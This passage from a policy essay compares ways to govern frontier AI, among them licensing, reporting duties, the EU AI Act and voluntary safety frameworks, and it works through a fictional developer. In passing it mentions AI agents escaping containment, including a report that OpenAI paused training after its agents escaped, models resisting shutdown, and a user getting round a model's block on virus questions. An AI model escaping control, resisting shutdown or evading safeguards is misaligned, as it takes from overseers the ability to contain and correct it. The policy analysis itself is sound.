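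But a drug trial addresses a fairly narrow question. Patients with a known disease take a fixed dose of a substance that will be the same next year, and doctors count how many recover and how many are harmed. The FDA can then judge whether a blood-pressure pill's benefits outweigh its risks for people with high blood pressure. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses. It can write code and tutor children, it might help a terrorist, and some users will actively try to make it do harm. A regulator would have to weigh benefits and risks across much of the economy. The model's abilities can also change after approval when somebody finds a better way of using it, as happened when people found that GPT-3 solved more problems if prompted to reason step by step.

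A narrower test would avoid much of this. Under Altman's version, a regulator would check whether a model can do certain specified things, and a regulator concerned only with catastrophic risk would not need to weigh the model's value as a tutor. But the regulator would look only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

The comparison with experimental aircraft fits the development stage better. In the United States, as Anderljung and colleagues note, a new type of aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and has to fly under restrictions. The restrictions limit the damage if it crashes. The authorities do not ask for proof that the prototype is safe, because that would defeat the purpose of testing it. For AI, the equivalent would be a rule that developers train and test models in sealed-off computer systems. But a capable AI agent, unlike a prototype aircraft, might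 try to escape the test area.

Anderljung and colleagues' other example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain germs and toxins to register with the government, submit to inspections and undergo checks meant to keep dangerous people away from the material. The program is a good precedent for rules against theft, which are perhaps the least controversial part of any licence, because a developer can secure its weights without knowing exactly what the model can do. It is less useful for deciding who needs a licence, because the government has a list of the dangerous germs, but no one can list the dangerous models before developers train them.

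Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add the example of nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, the same two-step structure as Northgate's. But engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave before building it, and the regulator can compare the finished plant with the drawings, while AI developers have no equivalent drawings. The analogies show that requiring permission first is normal, even at the research stage, but each of those regulators can rely on knowledge about the product it regulates that AI regulators still lack.

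### Why ask first

The main argument for licences is that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. Fines and lawsuits work when a company can pay for the damage and learn from the experience. If a model helps someone to start a pandemic, no company could compensate the victims, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the company adds no deterrence. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Like Yudkowsky, they warn that after an AI disaster it may be too late to act.

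Licensing also shifts the job of producing evidence from the regulator to the developer. Under ordinary rules, an official must discover that something is wrong inside a company that knows far more about its own product. A developer who needs a licence has a strong reason to provide the evidence itself, because it cannot sell the model until it does.

Critics reply that a licence is only as reliable as the judgement of the officials who grant it. Blumenthal made the point himself at the hearing. He said he knew from more than two decades as a prosecutor and attorney general that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. Smith, who favours licensing, says that the science of evaluating AI "is very much in its infancy". This is a serious problem for the plan, because the public would take a licence to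 mean that somebody competent had checked the model. If an agency approved a dangerous model in good faith, people could be less watchful than if there were no agency. However, the same lack of knowledge would weaken every other option that depends on testing, and a licensing office would at least have the power to demand better tests.

Licensing could also delay useful models, leaving patients, students and businesses without them in the meantime. Altman warned the senators that rules which slowed American companies could let China or somebody else move ahead. The delay would be shorter if the regulator worked alongside the developer instead of starting after the developer had finished. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a regulator who watched those tests might have added little delay. By 2026, developers were releasing models much faster, so even a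 quick review would take up a large share of a model's useful life.

Another objection is that licensing would cover the wrong models. Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that people can commit fraud or fake a video with small, free models that no licence would cover. He would keep the proposed agency and safety standards, apply standards of behaviour to everyone who offers AI, and drop the licence. He is right about fraud and fake videos. Senator Mazie Hirono made a similar point to Altman, saying that nobody needs a licensing scheme to make companies label artificial images. But the argument doesn't address the risks for which Altman, Marcus and the Future of Life Institute wanted licences. A rule that covers only the strongest models makes sense if only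 those models could help to build a weapon.

### Who would gain from licences

Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. Many people concluded that the companies wanted licences to keep competitors out.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought licensing could not be enforced without drastic surveillance, because training costs keep falling. They also argued that licences would make AI more dangerous by concentrating the industry in a few companies. If thousands of products run on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all. A job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be turned down by every employer who uses it. The few companies that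 own the models would decide what people can say through them, and might shift the opinions of everyone who uses them. These companies could also use their official status to dismiss critics as amateurs. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a wide range of academics, companies and non-profits to build and examine the best models instead.

These dangers are real, but most come from concentration in general, and the cost of training had already concentrated the industry. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe licensing as non-proliferation, in which only a chosen group may build powerful models. Some licences work that way, but others, such as driving licences, go to anyone who passes the test, and none of the five proposals would have capped the number of licences. Their argument is therefore strongest if the conditions are so expensive or vague that only large companies can meet them.

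Whether licensing would put smaller companies at a disadvantage depends partly on where the threshold is set. Altman told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the rules should not burden small companies and open-source developers. A company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can probably afford some auditors and lawyers. The objection applies more strongly to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which would also have covered a small firm that makes facial-recognition software. No one can say what the licences would have cost, because no American developer has had to apply for one. To reduce the burden on smaller applicants, Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies.

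The evidence about motives is mixed. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the strictest category of the AI Act. In the same period, the company was asking American lawmakers to license future models. It may have wanted credit for supporting rules that would not burden it, but it may also have sincerely believed that the danger lay in future models. Altman did little to calm suspicions when a senator asked him about the power of a few large companies. He replied that concentration had dangers but also benefits, because the authorities would have fewer developers to watch.

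How a licensing system changes over time matters more than motives, and Wheeler has experience of this that the others lack. The FCC, which he chaired, managed more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Congress and the FCC originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licences. At the industry's urging, officials gradually weakened or dropped those duties, but the licences remained and protected their holders from competitors. In Wheeler's account, the system ended up serving the businesses it was meant to supervise.

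Wheeler's example is the best evidence of capture in this debate, but only part of it applies to AI. Every radio licence shuts somebody out, because two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place. AI models are not scarce in this way, as Wheeler acknowledges, and companies can train them at the same time. The slow erosion of duties he describes does apply to AI, because a regulator that depends on a handful of companies for its information, and whose staff hope to work for them one day, will find it hard to refuse them.

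Anderljung and colleagues list several precautions against regulatory capture: waiting periods before officials may take jobs in the industry, rotation of staff, and the involvement of independent experts and a wide range of groups in rule-making. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules. These measures reduce the risk of capture but don't remove it. They also make it harder to hire people who understand frontier models, because most of them work for the companies that develop the models.

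### Would American courts allow it?

Mark and Scher examined whether a licensing law would survive in American courts and concluded that it could, provided Congress writes it carefully. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder called for the worldwide halt, so the paper does not come from opponents of regulation.

Mark and Scher first consider free speech. The US First Amendment makes courts very suspicious of any "prior restraint", a rule that stops people from publishing something without official approval. Whether it protects AI models is an open question. In the 1990s a federal appeals court considered an encryption program called Snuffle, whose author could not publish it without a government licence. The court treated the source code, which people write and read, as expression, but did not extend this to the version that only a machine can read. Mark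 and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, because they resemble the machine's version and nobody communicates ideas through billions of numbers. It probably does protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, and text that people produce with one.

If a court found that a licence restricts speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal to a judge. The government would also have to justify each refusal, which would conflict with what many supporters wanted. The Future of Life Institute and Marcus would require the developer to prove that its model is safe before getting permission. A court might instead require the government to show that the model is dangerous, which is much harder when nobody has good tests.

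The purpose of the tests would matter too. Courts more readily accept rules that apply regardless of what someone says. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a bioweapon singles out a topic, so the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think it could do so. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher expect judges to find bioweapons a more convincing danger than loss of control, which may seem too speculative.

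The larger obstacle, in their view, is administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency may not settle matters of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly authorized it to. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to strike down a federal plan that would have pushed power companies from coal towards cleaner energy. In 2024 it ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. No existing agency has authority over what AI models can do, so Congress, rather than the president, would have to create a licensing system.

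Even then the agency might be too slow. An important federal rule can spend up to 90 days in review at the White House budget office, then 30 to 60 days open to public comment, or 180 if it is complex, and then up to 90 more days in a second review. If both reviews took the full 90 days, a new testing standard would take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write it and answer comments. By then, developers might have replaced the models it was written for. Congress can exempt an agency from parts of this procedure, and Mark and Scher say it should. They add that agencies often skip the comment stage by claiming an urgent reason, as they did for about a third of rules in one government survey. But these steps let outsiders object before a rule takes effect, and without them a determined industry or president could more easily influence the agency.

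### What became of the idea

The United States did not adopt licensing. President Biden's executive order required only reports, and OpenAI, which had done most to popularise licences, turned against them. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman what would happen if America set up a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and it misdescribed EU law, which does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Still, Altman had told a senator two years earlier that OpenAI had been calling for licences.

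Altman's reversal complicates the charge of regulatory capture. If licensing favoured established companies, OpenAI stood to gain more from it in 2025 than in 2023. The company may have decided that licences would burden it more than its rivals, especially foreign ones. Or it may have been responding to the new administration, which wanted faster development. Neither explanation suggests that legislators could ever have relied on the company's support.

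In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer who deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill is narrower than their 2023 framework and leaves out facial recognition. It is also weaker than a licence in one respect, since developers would have to submit to the tests but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A later plan for permanent oversight would settle whether the government could refuse a model. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking for legislation that would let the government block a dangerous training run.

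China has the nearest thing to a working licence. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service able to influence opinion. Although this is called a filing, in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before they launch. Baidu, for instance, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, with approval. By the end of 2024 the administration had registered 302 services.

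The test specifies what an applicant has to show, which none of the American proposals did. Technical requirements from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, require a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.

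China's experience suggests that prior approval need not stifle an industry, since hundreds of services have passed and companies such as DeepSeek have built strong models under the system. But it also strengthens the objection that an office with the power to keep dangerous models off the market can use that power to suppress unwelcome opinions. Many of the 31 risks concern politics and public order, and Mark and Scher mention that DeepSeek's R1 model responds with a request to "talk about something else" when users bring up the Tiananmen Square protests. The potential for censorship is why American courts would look closely at the wording of a test.

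The Chinese rules also do little about the risks that worried Altman's audience in 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and they exempt research and internal use. A laboratory may therefore train a model of any size and run it on its own computers without seeking approval.

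## Binding safety rules without prior permission

Baseline rules let a developer train and release a model without prior permission, provided it tells the government what it is doing and meets minimum duties. Supporters in 2023 thought government should start with these rules because a licensing office would have had no accepted standard to apply. Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules written too early could lock in bad requirements, and wanted governments to begin at once by supporting better tests and collecting information. Tests and standards are still far from finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls risk management for general-purpose AI "nascent", the word Anderljung and colleagues used for safety standards three years earlier.

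The other half of the case was that policymakers knew only what the companies chose to tell them, as Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) observed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Officials did not know who was training a model stronger than GPT-4 or what safety tests its developer was running, and the companies could only guess about each other. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI since 2018. All three authors accepted that the companies were mostly careful, but they thought it undemocratic for executives who answer to shareholders to decide alone how fast the technology should spread.

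Many supporters saw these duties as a first step. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to require registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and to be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally dangerous models later. Reporting duties are useful even if licensing follows, since officials must find models before they can license them. They are also easier to agree on than licences, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can accept reporting as a fairly easy way to find out whether it is.

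### One developer under baseline rules

Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer from the previous section, builds the same model in a country with baseline rules but no licences. It can rent computing power and start training whenever it likes.

One of Northgate's duties would be to register the model. Hadfield and colleagues proposed requiring this for models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Northgate would confidentially tell a government registry the model's size, how it was trained and on what data, and its known capabilities. It would keep the weights and the data itself private. The government would learn who is responsible for each of the strongest models and how quickly those models are improving.

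Hadfield and colleagues would also make it illegal to use an unregistered model. This would strengthen the register, because Northgate's customers would ask for proof of registration and so help enforce the rule. The penalties for an inadequate or deceptive disclosure would include removal from the register, which would take the model off the market. Northgate would not lose its registration for accurately disclosing that a model was dangerous.

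They also expected registration to expose bad actors, because honest developers would register and the rest would attract attention. That works only if the government has another way to detect developers who don't register.

Reports of large training runs could provide one. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government identify every data centre able to train a frontier model efficiently and, as in Microsoft's plan, require its owner to check who is renting large amounts of computing power. Their paper, *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, answered a call for ideas from the White House science office. If Northgate and its data centre both report the run, officials learn of the model months before release and can compare the two accounts. If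 only the data centre reports it, officials know to contact Northgate.

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a set of recommendations that followed its open letter, was stricter. Northgate would have to complete a risk assessment, with a detailed plan for reducing the dangers, before it could get large amounts of computing power, and the chips would alert regulators to an unauthorised run. The institute did not say whether an official would have to approve the assessment, which would make the requirement a training licence in effect.

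Northgate must also assess the model's risks before release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted assessors to determine which dangerous capabilities every model has and how reliably it does what its developers and users intend. Because training can take months, they suggested testing copies saved during training as well as the finished model. Testers should compare what people can do with the model to what they can already do without it. If anyone can find the recipe for a weapon in a library, a model that repeats the recipe adds little danger.

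Halfway through training, Northgate's testers again find that the model gives far better help with growing a dangerous virus than any earlier model. Under the licensing system, the regulator could stop the training until Northgate had proved its safeguards. Under baseline rules, Northgate would record and report the result, decide for itself what safeguards are enough, and continue training.

The regulator's next step depends on how legislators wrote the duty. If the law requires only an assessment, Northgate complies by writing down that it considers the risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute complained that the voluntary American framework of the time also let companies "accept" risks they were creating for everybody else. If the law also requires Northgate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the regulator can punish it for releasing the model with poor safeguards. But somebody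 then has to decide what level is acceptable, which is difficult for the same reason licensing was: the standards don't exist. Unlike under licensing, Northgate can sell the model while this is being argued over. That benefits Northgate if the model is harmless but puts the public at risk if it isn't.

Northgate's own testers have a reason to find the model safe, so most of these plans include an outside audit. Anderljung and colleagues wanted auditors who are skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities, can use it under realistic conditions and have enough time and money, because a shallow audit gives false assurance. They also wanted the findings to reach the public or a regulator, and a quick way to check each update. Fist and colleagues added that auditors might need to retrain the model to see what a criminal could turn it into. They also said that auditors' pay should not depend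 on their verdict and that some tests should stay secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them.

The Future of Life Institute again went furthest. It wanted accredited auditors to certify every powerful general-purpose model before release, and to refuse certification if the developer could not show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks. This in effect requires prior permission, because Northgate would still need approval before release, though from a private auditor instead of an official.

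After release, a user finds a way round the block on questions about viruses, and Northgate files an incident report. The regulator can check whether the same trick works on other companies' models and warn them. It can also act outside the AI industry, such as by asking companies that make DNA to order to watch for suspicious requests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) says that government is best placed to address some dangers, and gives this as one of three reasons for reporting, along with raising awareness and encouraging developers to manage risks better. On this view, a report can be useful even to officials who have no power over the model.

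What developers must report depends on how the rules define an incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes incident reporting as sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm. Nobody has yet grown a virus with Northgate's help, so a duty written in those words might not cover the failed block. For catastrophic risks, a regulator needs to hear about near misses, because the first real case could be the disaster the rules are meant to prevent.

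All these reports depend on Northgate's honesty. An engineer who knows that the company left a bad test result out of its assessment may be the only person able to tell the regulator, and needs legal protection against being sacked for doing so. Companies' own promises of protection vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Microsoft offered anonymity and protection from retaliation, and that xAI promised to protect staff who went to government agencies about imminent threats to the public. OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise not to retaliate. A law would give employees the same protection wherever they worked, and they could enforce it in court.

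Finally, Northgate has to protect its model weights from theft, and its regulator can inspect the security just as a licensing office would. Fist and colleagues also wanted minimum cybersecurity standards for the data centres. The regulator's files would attract spies too, since they would describe every frontier model in the country. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised the regulator to collect only the information it clearly needs and to share it with few people.

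If Northgate ignores these duties, the regulator could publicize the breach, impose fines or, in very serious cases, ban it from the market. Anderljung and colleagues took these penalties from finance, where American regulators can also bar individuals from running public companies. They thought the regulator would also need powers to demand documents and inspect premises in order to discover breaches.

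### What experts agreed on

Few people in the field objected to the practices themselves. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey published in May 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading laboratories should do, and 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. 98% agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models, and 94% wanted a risk assessment before training as well. Alaga and Schuett later cited the survey in support of coordinated pausing.

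Such agreement is unusual in this field and makes the practices hard to dismiss as eccentric. But Schuett and colleagues chose whom to ask, and people who already took the risks seriously may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also did not have to choose between the practices or say what they would give up for them. Most importantly, the statements were about what laboratories should do rather than what the law should require, so an executive could agree with all 50 and still oppose any bill to make them compulsory.

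### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 imposed the first reporting duty on American frontier developers. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights and how it was protecting them. It also had to hand over the results of its safety tests, including any on biological weapons, hacking and whether the model could copy itself. The order did not clearly require companies to run such tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

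Biden could require these reports without Congress because the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents various powers over industry for national defence, lets them demand information from companies. The Act was a poor basis for anything beyond reporting, which helps explain why the order did not require audits or set a safety standard. Critics thought that even the reports stretched a law meant for wartime supplies. Fist and colleagues had suggested a different method, making good safety practices a condition of government contracts.

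A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would have required companies to report every quarter, but it had not made them final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The duty had lasted less than 15 months. Companies had reported in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell what officials learned or whether any report changed a decision. That is a pity, because the United States has run no other national test of the idea.

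### The European dispute

The European Union put its duties in a law, which is much harder to cancel, but it nearly left them out. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Its June 2023 version would have required these developers to assess and reduce risks and to enter their models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues preferred the confidential registry they had proposed, which would protect trade secrets and, at first, impose no other duties.

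In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, and a negotiating session broke down. The three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits and face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the danger lies in how people use a model and that lawmakers should not impose untested requirements on a fast-changing technology. They also wanted to protect Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to catch up with much richer American rivals. Heavy paperwork would have hurt these two companies more than their rivals.

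Parliament's negotiators would not accept codes alone. Their best argument was that a law regulating only the uses of AI puts the duty to fix a model's faults on those least able to do it. A hospital or small software firm that builds on somebody else's model cannot inspect the model's training or remove a dangerous ability.

The December 2023 deal divided general-purpose models into two groups. Developers of all such models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its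 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The three governments failed to prevent binding rules but won substantial concessions on the details. The heavier duties fall on far fewer companies than Parliament had wanted, and developers can still use codes to show that they are obeying the law. The duties have applied since August 2025.

| Duty | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
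|---|---|---|
| Registration | No register, but companies report who holds the weights | Developers notify the Commission, which publishes a list of models |
| Large training runs | Report current and planned runs above 10^26 operations | Notify within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of knowing that the model will |
| Risk assessment | Report the results of safety tests | Test the model, and assess and reduce its risks |
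| Outside audit | None | Not compulsory, but the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |
| Incident reports | None | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection under the EU's general whistleblower law |
| Security | Report the measures taken | Provide an adequate level of protection |

Under the order, officials would have learned that Northgate's model was good at helping with viruses if Northgate had chosen to test for it. The EU law requires Northgate to look for such risks and address them.

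### Would the duties work?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that governments can carry out such duties well. The eleven authors are mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, and include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the call for a registry the year before. They examine proposals for regulating AI in general, from hiring software to chatbots, and ask whether the technology and agencies each proposal needs exist, and whether it would reduce the harm it targets.

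Guha and colleagues begin with biological weapons. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported in 2023 that chatbots could point students without scientific training towards viruses able to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and concluded that governments might do better to regulate the laboratories that make DNA to order. But governments can regulate both AI models and these laboratories, and Anderljung and colleagues had asked for DNA screening as well. The comparison with Wikipedia is also based on the chatbots of 2023, and will stop being true once a model offers much more than an encyclopaedia does. Officials will know that this has happened only if somebody shows them the results of newer tests, so to that extent the objection supports a duty to report those results.

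Critics also worry that a register would overwhelm its keepers, since Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models. Guha and colleagues add that registration could burden the academics and open-source developers who have taught the public much of what it knows about these models. These are strong objections to registering AI in general but weak ones to registering only frontier models. When the Commerce Department proposed its detailed reporting rules in 2024, it expected them to cover no more than about 15 companies. The threshold might miss a smaller model that is dangerous, but the developer of a harmless model above it would only have to do some paperwork, whereas licensing could delay the model by months.

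Their evidence on verification is harder to rebut. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day for lateness. In one sample, almost 55% of trials had broken the rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. The government has not done much better at reporting on itself. When a 2020 order told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, at most half of those known to use it published a list, and the border agency at first left out its face-scanning system.

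Guha and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, from research in which hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. But a hedge fund's clients are sophisticated investors who lose money if it lies to them, so they have good reason to read its filings closely. Northgate's customers mostly want a model that works well. The people a pandemic would kill are not its customers and will never see its reports, so the government has to do the checking when the risks are catastrophic.

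Outside auditors could do some of this work, but Guha and colleagues show how easily an audit can become a formality. New York City required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, then twice delayed enforcing the law, partly because companies could not tell what the auditors should measure. HireVue, which sells such software, advertised that it had passed a civil-rights audit after apparently limiting what the auditors could examine. Even honest inspectors disagree. In one experiment, health inspectors who looked at identical conditions differed 60% of the time on whether to record a major violation.

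Better design can make inspections and audits more reliable. Training and peer review made the health inspectors more consistent. In an Indian experiment on pollution, auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they audited no longer paid them. American accountants have had an overseer since the Enron scandal, and researchers have found that its inspections improve audits, although it still expected to find faults in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. An audit of Northgate would be harder than any of these because safety has no agreed definition of the kind accountants have for profit.

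Guha and colleagues are also pessimistic about how quickly standards can be agreed. American officials began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but airports and visa offices did not all take prints of ten fingers until 2008. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government in 2022, so agencies would struggle to write standards themselves or to judge what companies send them. Hadfield and colleagues had suggested that running a registry would partly solve the staffing problem by building up a core of officials who understand the technology. This might work if the government can pay those officials enough to keep them.

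Despite these doubts, Guha and colleagues make recommendations close to the baseline rules. They want developers to report harmful incidents to the government, as drug and aviation companies do, and they want third-party audits under an oversight body like the one for accountants. They argue that both measures would help officials learn about new dangers without a huge increase in staff. Like supporters of the baseline rules, they therefore see the government's lack of knowledge as the first problem to solve.

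They differ more on who should solve it. Fist and colleagues wanted Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI. Guha and colleagues advised against a single new AI agency, because at least eight federal bodies already regulate AI in areas such as medical devices, housing, lending and self-driving cars, and a new agency would have to take over their powers or work around them. That is a good reason not to have one agency regulate all AI, but it is less persuasive for frontier models, because the existing bodies mostly deal with products and services that people already use. None of the eight is responsible for reviewing reports of dangerous capabilities in a model that is still being trained, such as unusual skill at growing viruses.

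## Voluntary commitments by companies

An AI company could voluntarily promise to do almost everything that baseline rules would require. In 2023, many people wanted governments to start with such promises, partly because companies can make them quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House on 4 May, and seven companies announced voluntary commitments eleven weeks later, on 21 July. By contrast, about four years passed between the first draft of the EU's AI Act and the date its duties for general-purpose models took effect.

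The companies also knew far more than officials about how to test a frontier model, and they could drop a test that proved useless without waiting for a legislature to act. Lawmakers could see which practices worked and then make them compulsory. The companies accepted that voluntary commitments would come first and binding rules later when they said in 2023 that their commitments would last until rules on substantially the same matters came into force.

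Some people want promises to replace law altogether. They argue that the technology changes too fast for legislators, and that companies already have enough reason to be careful because a disaster would ruin them. President Trump has become the most powerful supporter of this view. In September 2026 he said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He also said the models were so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

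Frontier models are hard to inspect, and governments have too few people who can do it. But if officials cannot tell whether a model is safe, the public cannot check whether its developer has kept a promise to make it safe. Fear of ruin is also a weak safeguard against catastrophe, for the same reason that fines are. The case for starting with promises holds despite these objections, provided that laws follow.

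### What seven companies promised in July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, about half of which outsiders could check. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts try to get harmful output from each model before release, including help with biological weapons or hacking. They would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests and limitations. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them.

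Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety report. Critics noticed immediately when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish one. But even the promises that could be checked set no minimum standard. The companies did not say how long outside experts would have to examine a model, or what result would stop a release. A developer could find a serious danger, describe it in the report and still release the model.

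The promise to protect unreleased model weights was specific, but outsiders had no way to check whether the companies kept it. The companies would limit access to employees who needed the weights for their work, and would watch for theft by insiders. Because the promise covered only unreleased weights, Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days earlier, could go on publishing others.

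The remaining promises were so vague that a company could hardly break them. The signatories would work towards sharing information about dangers with governments and each other, prioritize research on risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI to help with society's greatest challenges. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promise somewhat more concrete by founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing information.

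The commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then on the market, and they added little to what the leading developers already did. OpenAI had already paid outside experts to test GPT-4, published a report on the results and offered rewards for finding security flaws. Still, a public promise can make it more embarrassing for a company to drop a good practice when it is in a hurry. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

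### Policies for when a test finds danger

The White House commitments did not say what a company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic tried to address this on 19 September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the documents now called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic modelled its levels on those of biology laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs.

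A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds, as worded in 2024, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against this threshold, partly by giving people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants scored an average of 25% with only the internet and 63% when they also had the model.

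Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model in May 2025 under stricter safeguards. These included filters that block conversations about making such weapons and tighter limits on moving the weights out of the company's computers. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model had reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause.

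Northgate would benefit from such a policy. When its testers found that the half-trained model was good at helping people grow viruses, its managers would already have decided what to do, before any product launch depended on the decision. But the same managers could also change the policy.

Anthropic changed its policy more than once. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security requirements so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against its most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors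 were racing ahead. The new version had stricter disclosure rules, requiring regular public reports on risk and outside reviews of some of them.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Google DeepMind tightened its framework that September, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and expanding its coverage of models that might resist being shut down.

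Kaplan's argument about competition is also an argument for a collective pause, and Anthropic was consistent when it called for a globally coordinated mechanism four months later. But its reversal is the best evidence that a company's promise to stop is unreliable. The promise lasted less than two and a half years and, as far as outsiders know, Anthropic never had to stop anything because of it. OpenAI's record is a partial counterexample. Its framework allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to rivals, but it twice paused training unilaterally in 2026, after its agents had escaped.

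### Did the companies keep their promises?

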